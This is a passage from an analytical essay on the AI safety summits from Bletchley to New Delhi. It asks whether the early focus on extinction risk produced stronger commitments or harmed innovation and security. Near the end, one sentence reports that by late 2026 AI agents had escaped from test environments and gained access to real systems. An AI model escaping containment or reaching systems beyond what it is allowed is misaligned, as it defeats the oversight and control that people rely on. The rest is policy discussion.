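Safety governance can even start with discussion of a technology's benefits. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Campos and Touzet (2025) recall the early nuclear conferences, above all the one in Geneva in 1955, where governments shared knowledge about civilian uses of nuclear technology. The meetings drew attention to nuclear safety and helped to create an international forum for discussing it at the height of the Cold War. Perhaps Britain, too, could have begun with the benefits of AI rather than catastrophe.

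The comparison is weaker in one respect, because AI in 2023 had no equivalent of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 1955 everyone had seen what happened to those cities, so nobody needed a conference to establish that nuclear technology could be catastrophic. This difference is the best reason to think somebody had to make the case for severe risk from AI before governments would build anything to deal with it, although it did not have to be a prime minister at a summit.

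### Why the later summits cannot settle it

The Paris and New Delhi summits are a poor test of whether the early focus on extreme risk produced the commitments. The commitments got weaker when the summits stopped concentrating on extreme risk, but almost everything else changed as well.

| | From Bletchley to Seoul | From Seoul to Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Place of extreme risk | Still prominent, but leaders added two other goals | Mostly off the main stage |
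| Countries taking part | The same 28 participants, counting the EU | Over 100 countries |
| Host | Britain, then South Korea with Britain | France with India |
| US administration | Biden throughout | Biden, then Trump |
| Commitments on severe risk | Stronger | Weaker |

The change in the United States matters most. The new administration revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had stipulated that the Paris statement must not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Even if President Macron had wanted a second Bletchley, he would still have needed American agreement. The talk of extinction may have helped to provoke this hostility, in which case the early focus did harm that only appeared later. But the administration also objected to environmental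 language and to the UN, so its hostility extended well beyond existential risk.

Seoul makes a cleaner comparison because the countries and the American administration stayed the same. Promises about extreme risk became firmer there even as the agenda widened, which counts against the idea that existential risk has to dominate a summit for it to be useful. Tabassi could fairly reply that groundwork is supposed to make the next stage easier, and that firmer promises at Seoul are what successful groundwork would produce. Both readings fit the facts, and four summits are too few to choose between them.

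Calling Bletchley necessary would therefore overstate its contribution. The United States and several leading companies were already working on guardrails, and would probably have arrived at testing and some kind of safety framework without the summit. It sped up some of this work and spread it to countries and companies that would otherwise have started later or not at all. Nobody can say with any confidence how much of that was due to the focus on extreme risk and how much to having a small meeting with a deadline.

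### Did the focus harm innovation?

Some critics think the early focus did a different kind of damage. In *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, argued that governments that signed the declaration had legitimised the belief that AI was an existential risk, and that this would "seriously undermine" support for using it. Castro doubted that policymakers would pay for advances in AI that might bring the world closer to catastrophe. Castro also argued that the United States had the most to lose, because most of the other signatories had no frontier AI companies for future rules to affect.

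Castro's think tank has ties to the industry. Before the New Delhi summit, it co-hosted an official event in Washington with sponsorship from Google, as Omaar and Kertai (2026) report in *Event Recap*. These ties are relevant, but they don't refute the argument.

Castro's argument starts weakly because the declaration warns of "catastrophic" harm and never mentions existential risk. Castro has better evidence from the speeches. Michelle Donelan opened the summit by comparing AI to the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer and called for similar efforts to "tackle an existential problem". Her comparison offers only limited support, though, because the ozone treaty did not stop people from buying refrigerators.

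The prediction has also held up poorly. France and the EU both endorsed the Bletchley warning, and 15 months later they announced huge AI investment plans in Paris, so fear of the technology did not stop policymakers from funding it. In Castro's defence, governments were dropping the subject by then, much as Castro had advised. If they had talked about extinction for ten years, investment might have suffered.

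Castro also conceded that "virtually all stakeholders agree that there should be some guardrails," and wanted other countries to recognise the new US AI Safety Institute, which could define terms such as "frontier models" and write guidelines for red-teaming. Castro disliked the reason governments gave for this work more than the work itself.

Martin's worry is harder to dismiss, because he was thinking about security rather than growth. "Hype hurts security," he wrote. Ten or twenty years earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", but the attack hardly materialised. Meanwhile they paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale.

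His analogy depends on the feared event not happening, but by late 2026 AI agents had already escaped from test environments and gained access to real systems. It also fits some guardrails better than others. Preparing for an attack can be a waste if it never comes, but a test that shows whether a model helps novices with cyberattacks is still useful against ordinary criminals.

Dropping the language of extinction did not by itself bring better rules either. In *The Paris AI Summit*, written for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from rhetoric about existential threats. They still called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance.
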